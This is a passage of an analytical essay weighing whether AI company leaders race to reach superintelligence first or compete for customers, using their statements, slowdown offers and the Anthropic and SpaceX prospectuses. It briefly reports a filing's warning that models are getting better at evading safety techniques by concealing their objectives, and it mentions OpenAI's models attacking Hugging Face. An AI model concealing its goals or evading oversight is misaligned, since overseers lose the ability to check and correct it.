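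If Altman is right, the strongest form of first arrival does drive some people in the industry. But he may have been thinking mainly of his rivals. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes another part of the post, where he said he was proud of refusing to give Musk "unilateral control" of OpenAI. The two men were about to face each other in court, so it helped Altman to present their quarrel as a fight over the ring. He also predicted in the post that demand for AI would be "essentially uncapped", which would benefit any company that sells it.

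The post isn't necessarily candid just because it reads as less polished than a company essay and Altman said he had been lying awake, angry about a critical profile in the *New Yorker*. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* said that Altman "excels at reassuring you that he is on your side", and that he tried hard in the post to find common ground with people who fear AI.

Altman returned to the subject in an October 2026 talk to OpenAI's staff, known publicly only through second-hand reports. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he went through three proposals for developing AI safely that people in the industry had discussed. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of that article, adds that The Information's reporters relied on two people who knew what had been said. The first proposal was an international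 inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The second was a merger of the leading labs, which Altman called the Demis plan after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The third, the "Eliezer plan" (presumably after the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), was for one company to get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else.

Altman reportedly preferred the inspectorate and rejected the third plan. He had said much the same in public, and the title of a Cheeky Pint podcast episode from that month, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), presents this as his settled view. The leak therefore makes his public position slightly more credible, though his company leaks so often that he must expect outsiders to hear what he tells his staff.

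In a more revealing and less flattering part of the talk, Altman told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind, and couldn't give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to coordinate. That makes it less likely that he would keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival he trusted. It doesn't show whether he meant the race for business customers or the race for the best model, because Anthropic, which Huxiu names as the rival he was worried about, competes with OpenAI for both.

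### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei has given the most detailed account of how competing could make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he described the "race to the top" as a process that works largely through recruitment, not a sprint to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe version. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, a few researchers turn down other companies because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell those companies why. Once several have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media have sometimes created similar pressure.

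This process could work even if Anthropic weren't first, because its rivals only have to want the same researchers. Amodei says so in a footnote, but he also says that the leading company in a race to the top can do more to raise other companies' standards. And he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The argument for Anthropic therefore depends on its good example outweighing the extra speed. Amodei thinks its record shows that it does, but to judge that he would need some idea of how careful and how fast the other companies would have been without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

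Anthropic has also put the argument more bluntly, commenting after an AI accord at the White House that "you can't do safety from second place". In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included that comment in a published list of things Anthropic had done that seemed inconsistent with its talk of slowing down. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this and two other items better. Amodei's essay appeared the following month, with the footnote saying that safety from second place does work to some extent.

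The blunt comment is probably the better guide to how Anthropic behaves, because a company that believed the footnote would find it easier to let someone else lead. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. In 2023 Anthropic had argued only that safety researchers needed to be near the front. Its leaders now make a stronger case for being in front, which is convenient for a company with investors and customers to please.

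Amodei also listed decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal commercially, such as supporting state AI laws and not selling to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial but thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and an in-house chip team. Amodei called these ordinary business, and they would be ordinary for a company in either race.

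### What the leaders tell their own staff

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has been more direct about being first than almost anyone else at the top of the five companies. In a February 2025 memo, he told staff working on Google's Gemini models that "the final race to AGI" was under way. The *New York Times*, which obtained the memo, reported that he thought Google had what it needed to win but would have to work much harder. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and said that 60 hours a week was the sweet spot for productivity.

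Brin called the race "final", which implies that it will end with a winner. That hardly describes competition for customers. He expected AGI to come when AI began to improve itself, so he told the team to concentrate on AI that writes code. He has no formal authority over Google DeepMind's research plans, but he and Larry Page, Google's other founder, together control a majority of Alphabet's votes. On the other hand, he was asking people to work 60-hour weeks and had to give them an exciting reason to do it. He also complained in the memo that Google put too many filters in its products and didn't trust its users, and he treated winning the race and pleasing users as one job.

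In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked to *Wired* in July 2025, Amodei said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it, but that it would be difficult to run a business on the rule that no bad person should benefit from its success. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and said Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without such money. In 2024 the company had reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy its shares because of national security concerns.

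Amodei expected critics to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, so he had little reason to write this message unless he believed it. It is good evidence that he would give up something he cared about to keep Anthropic near the front, but weaker evidence of why he wanted to be there. His staff had mostly chosen Anthropic for its mission, so he would have needed to justify the money in those terms even if he had mainly wanted a bigger business.

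A year later, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Amodei had expressed concern that Anthropic's huge financial rewards could make it harder to keep people who were committed to the mission. Fore also cites an Axios report that Anthropic had begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had answered that they would not be happy.

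No direct quotation from Amodei supports the reported worry, but it's plausible, because a company wouldn't want investors to read it shortly before a share sale. The interview question is a poor test of commitment. Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for coaching, and anyone who wants the $320,000 to $405,000 salary Anthropic was offering senior software engineers can learn the right answer. The question is slightly better as evidence about Anthropic. A company that never expected to put safety ahead of its share price would have less reason to raise the possibility with every recruit, although it might still ask because it wants employees who won't leave for a better offer.

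### Remarks by Zuckerberg and Hassabis in conversation

In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said on the podcast *Access* that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent "a couple of hundred billion dollars", but that he thought being late was a bigger risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be unprepared for what he thought would be the most important technology in history.

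We can roughly work out what Zuckerberg would have to believe for this to be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives early. If Meta builds fast, it wastes $200 billion in the other 90% of cases, an expected loss of $180 billion. Building slowly is then the worse choice only if being late would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion, roughly its market value at the time. If the chance is 50%, that threshold falls to $200 billion. So he must have thought either that early superintelligence was fairly likely or that missing it would be close to fatal for Meta.

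That is a stronger belief than Meta's public letter on personal superintelligence required, and shareholders usually dislike hearing that a company might waste $200 billion. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he didn't need to worry much about their reaction, and he was trying to hire researchers who wanted enormous amounts of computing power. He also said that being late would mean missing out on the new products and value that superintelligence would make possible. A company could lose $1.8 trillion because a rival took its customers, even if nobody gained a permanent lead.

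Hassabis has said more often than his rivals that he would have preferred AI to develop more slowly. He told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer, and researchers would have done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He has also complained about the commercial pressure on the field since ChatGPT came out. These remarks don't help Google sell Gemini, but they aren't entirely against his interest, because they present Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, as a scientist whom businesspeople forced into a race.

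Hassabis's statements fit with what DeepMind's founders did before ChatGPT, when they spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, so he probably means what he says. But he doesn't set Alphabet's budget, and by September 2026 he was the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His preference for a slower path is weak evidence of how fast Google will go, and Brin's memo may be better evidence.

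Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026, when asked, that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. Amodei said there that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis. He said he was confident that the two of them could work something out, though neither had prepared a plan for doing so.

### Offers to slow down if others do

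Anthropic made a more formal offer that June in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that full recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready. They thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. If there were a way to verify a slowdown or pause, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

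The condition is demanding because several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each with proof that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. They said that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but they didn't propose any. They accepted that a lab could pause alone immediately, but said this "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider discussion they wanted.

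On July 28, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Some signatories individually went further. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI's technical staff compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that the labs had to coordinate to survive.

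Amodei adopted the phrase for his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12. He now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and he proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and OpenAI made the same commitment.

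Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders at three of the other four companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz found Musk's support especially surprising because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk had, however, signed the open letter in 2023.

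The leaders had not all agreed to the same thing. Huamani (2026) collected their explanations in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. By that definition, a lab doing its safety work properly would already be pacing itself. Musk had suggested over the summer that competitors should get a week or two to review each new model. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body to test models for national security risks. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

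Amodei's own limit on the slowdown may rule out that much time. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead were six months, the companies could safely slow down by at most six months, and the rest would require China's agreement.

### Testing the offers

If companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios suggested, each would do best by racing while the others slowed down. Suppose a lab values this outcome at 4, a slowdown by everyone at 3, a race by everyone at 1 and slowing down alone at 0. A reluctant racer has different preferences. It might value a slowdown by everyone at 4 and racing alone at only 3. (These values are invented.)

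Both labs will race if they expect others to race, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Both will also accept a slowdown that binds everyone, since each prefers that to a race by everyone. They behave differently only if everyone else has slowed down and nobody is checking, in which case the first lab cheats and the reluctant racer doesn't. Anthropic's offer applies only with verification, which removes the chance to cheat. Asking for verification is sensible, but it means a lab of either type could make the same offer and keep it.

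The offers do count against the possibility that a company is confident of winning and wants to win whatever the danger. Such a company would prefer a race by everyone to a slowdown by everyone, so it would be less likely to make the offer sincerely. But it could make the offer insincerely, with little risk if it expected the condition to remain unmet. A promise that would cost $100 billion if it came due, with a 1% chance of coming due, has an expected cost of $1 billion, and good publicity might be worth that much to a company this size.

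A slowdown might not hurt the leading companies much. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may help persuade other companies to join, but it also means Anthropic's offer isn't evidence that it would give up customers.

Critics suspect that the offers serve the companies making them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic made its June offer days after reportedly filing confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests would hurt developers of open models, who compete with Anthropic. It quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summarized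 Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

The point about open models is reasonable, since Anthropic would gain from such a rule whether or not the rule was wise. The timing of the share sale is less suspicious than it looks. An article in Lawfare described the offer as a market leader saying it was prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products, which most investors would rather not hear. Some investors might have taken it as a sign of how powerful those products were becoming, but Anthropic could have given that impression without mentioning a pause.

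A company's efforts to bring the condition about are better evidence than its offer. Embedded evaluators make it harder to hide a training run or a broken promise, and Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been trying to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Huxiu, though they disagree about whether it should test models itself. Anthropic has also promised to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI research by January 15, 2027. These steps take up some staff time and reduce the companies' secrecy, but they don't yet slow research.

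Competition law gives the companies a partial excuse for not agreeing on more. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and the Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law discourages labs even from working together on safety. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support for this reason. But the law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know that the whole thing was a bid for favourable regulation. Their refusal wouldn't prove that, because a company racing reluctantly, out of fear of its rivals, would also refuse to slow down alone.

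Of the five leaders, only Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could act on its own. He said Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". He considers even a two-month lead very valuable, so a delay of several months should count as a sizeable sacrifice. But Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also expects demand to push companies towards safety. If so, Meta may have delayed the agent because customers wouldn't have wanted an unsafe one.

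Meta also had less to gain from a slowdown, because it was behind and a slowdown would probably have kept it there. Musk's company was in much the same situation, which makes his support more surprising than Altman's or Amodei's, although so far he has only expressed it in a few words on X. Zuckerberg took this position seven weeks after his chief scientist signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the statement only asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Still, when Zuckerberg and his chief scientist differ, Zuckerberg's view will determine what Meta does.

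Anthropic used to make a less conditional promise. According to Calvin, it had committed to slow or stop by itself if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risks were under control, but it dropped those commitments in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also wrote in November that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". That promise doesn't require anyone else to stop first, but Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met, and it would be deciding while its rivals kept going.

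## What Anthropic and SpaceX told prospective shareholders

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 can sue the company if its prospectus misled them about something important, and SpaceX took on the same liability when it went public in June.

Both companies mainly described a business. SpaceX told investors how much money there was to make from AI, and Anthropic told them about its mission, its customers and many dangers. The best evidence of a race for something other than business success is Anthropic's reported claim that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself.

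### What shareholders can sue over

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue if the company's S-1 misstated a material fact or left out a fact without which its other statements were misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company lied, so if Anthropic had accidentally overstated its revenue by a fifth, it could still owe them money.

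This makes companies careful with figures. Anthropic's first public filing, on October 26, had no results for the quarter that had ended 26 days earlier, and some people accused it of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic hadn't had time to prepare them to the required standard and expected them in the next version. They appeared on November 2. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes CNBC's account of the amended filing, which showed that revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 144% the quarter before. Anthropic had to disclose this sharp slowdown before investors paid for their shares.

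The law is much looser about ambition. Courts generally treat vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, as something no reasonable investor would rely on. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, though a company can be liable if leaving out facts makes the opinion misleading. This probably helps explain why both companies began their grandest claims with "we believe". Anthropic believes that the spread of AI through the economy is "one of the largest opportunities in history" to improve how people live and work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. SpaceX believes it has found "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". To win a case over either claim, a buyer would have to show that the company didn't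 believe it or had hidden good reasons to doubt it.

Companies have the opposite incentive with risks, because if a listed risk comes about, they can answer that buyers knew. Suppose, for illustration, that some event has a 1% chance of leading to a $10 billion lawsuit, and that a paragraph of warning would defeat the suit. The paragraph saves the company $100 million on average and takes a lawyer a few hours to write, so the lawyer will add it even if nobody at the company is worried.

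Several courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Statements about the present are therefore often much more informative in a risk section than statements about what "may" or "could" happen.

Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks, while SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 but sold them for $83, as Ingram (2026) noted in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*. The price might have been higher without the warnings, but they can't have put buyers off much if Anthropic was still able to raise it.

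### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX publicly filed for its IPO on May 20, 2026. The filing's mission, quoted in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026), has three goals: to have people living on more than one planet, to learn the universe's "true nature", and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The second goal is xAI's old mission. None of the three requires SpaceX to build superintelligence before anyone else, and none is about customers.

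SpaceX was much more specific about the money. Its total addressable market of $28.5 trillion, the revenue it would earn by winning every possible customer, leaves out China and Russia and breaks down as follows:

| Market | SpaceX's estimate |
|---|---|
| Business applications of AI | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising, which SpaceX counts as AI | $600 billion |
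| Satellite internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion |
| Space services | $370 billion |

To turn this into a forecast, SpaceX would have to say what share of the market it expects to win and in what year. A firm that could sell $1,000 of software a year to each of 10 million businesses has a $10 billion addressable market before it has any customers. If it expects to sign up 1% of those businesses within five years, it is forecasting annual revenue of $100 million by then. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, less than 0.07% of the market it claimed.

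Lichtenberg called such figures notoriously optimistic and noted that this one is roughly the annual output of the United States, but also thought investors couldn't easily dismiss the claim from a company with rockets, satellites, a social network and a giant cluster of AI computers. Investors in a fast-growing company need some idea of how large it could become, which they can't get from its current sales. One person familiar with SpaceX's finances told Reuters that anybody who valued only the businesses they could see would get nowhere near the price the market was likely to set.

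SpaceX's figure of $22.7 trillion for business applications implies something about how capable AI will become. Annual economic output outside China and Russia is roughly $95 trillion, so businesses would have to spend about a quarter of that on AI applications. That is hard to imagine unless AI does a large part of the work that employers now pay people to do, which is close to AGI as OpenAI defines it. SpaceX's sales pitch therefore seems to depend on something like AGI arriving eventually, but not on SpaceX getting there first, because an addressable market includes what rivals sell.

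SpaceX also marketed itself to investors as an AI company that meant to take business from the market's current favourites, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). SpaceX said it would send engineers to work in its customers' offices, and that its strategy "positions us competitively to pursue this rapidly growing opportunity". It stated its aim of gaining market share about as plainly as any of the five companies has.

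SpaceX also put most of its capital spending into AI. In 2025 the AI unit took $12.7 billion of the $20.7 billion total, more than rockets and satellites combined. The unit's operating loss of $6.4 billion exceeded Starlink's operating profit of $4.4 billion. These losses show that Musk takes AI seriously, but a company might accept them either because it was racing to build superintelligence or because it was entering late into what it thought was the largest market in history.

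SpaceX also connected AI to its older ambitions, arguing that AI could speed up space exploration and that only space could supply the energy AI would need. 1440's *SpaceX's S-1 or 'prospectus' revealed many previously unknown details about the company* highlighted its desire to "harness the sun to power a truth-seeking artificial intelligence". SpaceX planned to start putting AI computers into orbit as early as 2028. These aims come closer than the sales plan to treating powerful AI as an end in itself, though a company that owns rockets also has a commercial reason to want data centres in space.

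In the risk section, SpaceX wrote that its orbital computing projects involve unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", as Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* reported. Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, found this far more cautious than the vision Musk had described in public. The warning shows that Musk's public statements left out doubts that SpaceX considered important enough to tell investors. It doesn't show that SpaceX disbelieves its own plans, as Jalopnik's headline claims, because the company's lawyers would have wanted the same sentence even if everyone there had been confident.

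### How Anthropic presented its mission and its customers

Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders in a letter that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company in large part to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The phrase "in large part" leaves room for other reasons. Ortutay noted that Anthropic presented the share offering itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The founders thus describe the money as a means to the mission, as OpenAI does when it explains its need for investors.

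The letter describes the mission in terms of how AI turns out for the world and doesn't say who should build it first. A reader who knows Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier can connect the two, but a company that only wanted customers could have signed the same letter.

Anthropic put its public purpose next to stockholders' financial interests on the cover page of its *Form S-1* (2026). The placement partly protects the company if shareholders later complain that it gave up profit for humanity's sake.

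The sales material was more ordinary. Anthropic posted a video in 11 chapters on the website it set up for the offering. One chapter covers frontier and safety research together. Others cover products, computing power, strategy for selling to businesses and the financial model, and three feature the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. The site also listed more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, over 12 times as many as a year before. Investors want to see customers, so this emphasis is weak evidence of what Anthropic would choose if it had to give some of them up.

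In this pitch, safety helps sell the product. Ortutay observed that Anthropic tries to win business customers by emphasizing how careful it is, and that the combination of AI's enormous risks and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point. A bank or a hospital would obviously prefer a model that doesn't leak its records or take strange actions on its own. If such customers pay more for a safe model, a company that wants only market share will still invest in safety, so that spending isn't evidence of any other motive.

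However, customers pay only for the kinds of safety that help them. A bank benefits from a reliable model, but not from Anthropic holding back a powerful one for six months because it might help somebody build a weapon. Anthropic's willingness to take safety measures that don't help its customers would set it apart from a careful software company, and Mowshowitz thought it had played this down in the filing. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and it understated both the danger and how much it would give up to reduce it.

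He credits Anthropic elsewhere for bold stands that cost it a good deal. If he is right on both counts, the company has been more willing to sacrifice money than it told prospective shareholders. A company that adjusts its message to its audience would be expected to do this, whichever goal it prefers.

### Whether Anthropic's business depends on closing the loop

In its June essay on AI that builds AI, Anthropic used "closing the loop" to mean a possible future stage in which AI agents can build and train models themselves, with Claude continuously improving Claude. Mowshowitz used the same phrase when he called self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and wrote that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

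Anthropic's own sentences are more guarded, at least the ones that reporters have quoted. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a "large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. This is a statement about the present, so Anthropic would be liable if it were false. It shows that AI models already do some of the work of developing AI.

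Anthropic also wrote that progress driven by its own models might go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It warned that if it couldn't get enough computing power, or divided it badly among its uses, it might fail to train competitive models or serve its customers properly. Anthropic thus admits that research and customers compete for the same computers, but it doesn't say which would come first in a shortage. Mowshowitz's summary goes further than any of these sentences. They show that AI does much of Anthropic's research and that falling behind would hurt the business, but they don't show that the company expects to fail without full self-improvement.

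Two Chinese articles fill part of the gap. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of the October filing, lists recursive self-improvement among the dangers Anthropic described, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), a hostile profile of the founders, complains that co-founder Tom Brown treated recursive self-improvement as a selling point for the listing. A warning about losing to rivals could be a lawyer's precaution, but a founder has no legal reason to include self-improvement in a sales pitch. Mowshowitz's reading is probably right in substance, though the word "core" is his own judgement.

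How Anthropic charges its customers makes the claim plausible. According to the October summary, about 83% of its 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges. Customers who pay this way can increase their spending ninefold in a year, as Anthropic's existing customers did on average, but they can also move their work to another company's model very quickly. Mowshowitz attributed the slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period when people disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If being slightly worse for a few months can slow Anthropic's growth, a rival whose AI had begun to improve itself quickly could take most of its business.

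Here self-improvement is a way to keep customers, whereas in the founders' letter customers and investors exist to support the mission. Both can be true. But the argument about rivals makes self-improvement much weaker evidence that Anthropic is racing to arrive first, because a company that cared only about market share would also have this plan and this fear.

Better evidence would be a statement that the first company to achieve self-improvement would keep its lead permanently, or that Anthropic would keep its best self-improved models for its own use. Anthropic could fear losing without self-improvement and still expect to share the market with OpenAI, even if OpenAI achieved it a month earlier.

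*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint declaration published in response to the share offering, goes further. It says Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control and leaving power in too few hands, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the mathematician Peter Scholze and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster, also signed, as did founders of other AI companies who may compete with Anthropic.

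The signatories disagree about so much else that they probably didn't sign out of a shared interest. They are right that Anthropic's position is uncomfortable, because the company lists self-improvement among the dangers of AI and apparently also tells investors that it can't do without it. But the word "first" comes from the critics. Anthropic would presumably answer, as Amodei usually does, that it is better to keep a careful company at the front. The filing gives investors no more reason to believe this than his essays do.

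By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators in regardless of what other developers did, but that the rest of its plan for pacing frontier AI development would have to cover the whole industry. Amodei had already said this in public. Repeating it in a prospectus makes it more credible, since investors would care a great deal whether the company planned to slow its own research while its competitors carried on.

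### What the warnings of catastrophe show

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It added that some people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned might decline as a result. It said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

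Nolan called Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public, while Mowshowitz complained that they mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, and Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with Anthropic's other statements. Both comparisons are fair. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is higher than the risk section would lead a reader to expect.

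Amodei's public estimate also limits what the warning can show about motive. Leaving that possibility out of the prospectus would have exposed the company to lawsuits from shareholders who lost money in an AI disaster. Anthropic's lawyers would have insisted on the warning whether its leaders were racing to build AGI safely, simply racing to build it, or just selling software.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, found that Anthropic had listed its own candour as a hazard, because its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". If so, Amodei's essays about catastrophe expose the company to some legal risk, since a plaintiff could cite them after something goes wrong. A company that only wanted customers would have a reason to say less. But it might decide that a reputation for building the most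 powerful and most carefully guarded models was worth a few expensive lawsuits, so the warning is modest evidence that Anthropic's worry is sincere, and it doesn't show that Anthropic needs to be first.

Chakravorti mainly complains that Anthropic treated every harm as a risk to itself. The filing presents job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power as things that might damage the company, and it doesn't mention workers who lose their skills by relying on AI. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would set out how Anthropic's products might harm everybody else. He also points out that the company's existing public benefit reports describe its efforts but not their results.

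As a criticism of the prospectus this is a little unfair. Its job is to tell buyers what could happen to their money, and Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this kind of openness towards investors is one of the strengths of American markets. But Chakravorti has a good point about the public benefit reports. If Anthropic wants people to believe that its purpose constrains it, evidence of results would do far more than another page of warnings. (He also runs the register of AI harms that he recommends as a model, so he has an interest in the idea.)

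### What the founders' votes allow

Outside shareholders can't decide whether either company puts revenue or speed first. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits and belongs to a company they own together. That share lets them elect the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't choose. Other employees get a separate class of shares that vote on only a few matters, and Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of Anthropic's large business partners hold nonvoting shares.

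At SpaceX, Musk alone has this power, whereas Anthropic's founders would have to agree among themselves to use it. Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the holders of that class elect a majority of the board however everyone else votes. If he wanted to spend all of Starlink's earnings on building superintelligence, he wouldn't need to persuade anyone who bought shares in June.

This kind of control is useful to anyone with a plan that shareholders might dislike. Most shareholders would be happy to compete for customers, so the control fits a race to arrive first slightly better than a race for customers. The difference is small because founders of ordinary technology companies also like to keep control, as Zuckerberg did at Facebook, where he built an advertising business.

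According to Huxiu's profile, the founders pledged to give away 80% of their shares, with a note that they could revoke the pledge. If they keep it, the desire for personal wealth explains less of what they do. It still wouldn't show what they are racing for, since people who plan to give away billions of dollars have as much reason to earn them as those who plan to keep them.

At the Nasdaq ceremony on November 19, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not give in to commercial or political pressure. The founders' votes protect it against pressure from shareholders but not from suppliers. Fortune reported that the amended filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. About $114.5 billion of the commitments Huxiu counted in October were to Google, which owns one of Anthropic's main rivals.

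Spread evenly over ten years, $895 billion is about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion works out to $68 billion a year, before subtracting other costs. The company also had about $131 billion in hand before the share sale, by Mowshowitz's count. So it can pay its bills for now, but it has to keep growing or raising money.

Either race would justify signing these contracts, so they don't reveal a motive. They do affect what Anthropic can afford to do about its motive later. Amodei has written that the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Some of the contracts have a way out. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reports that either side can leave the SpaceX contract, at $1.25 billion a month, with 90 days' notice. If the others are harder to leave, Anthropic could stop training new models and still owe hundreds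 of billions of dollars for the computers, and the obvious way to pay would be to sell access to its existing models.

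## Earnings calls, fundraising pitches and the Microsoft contract

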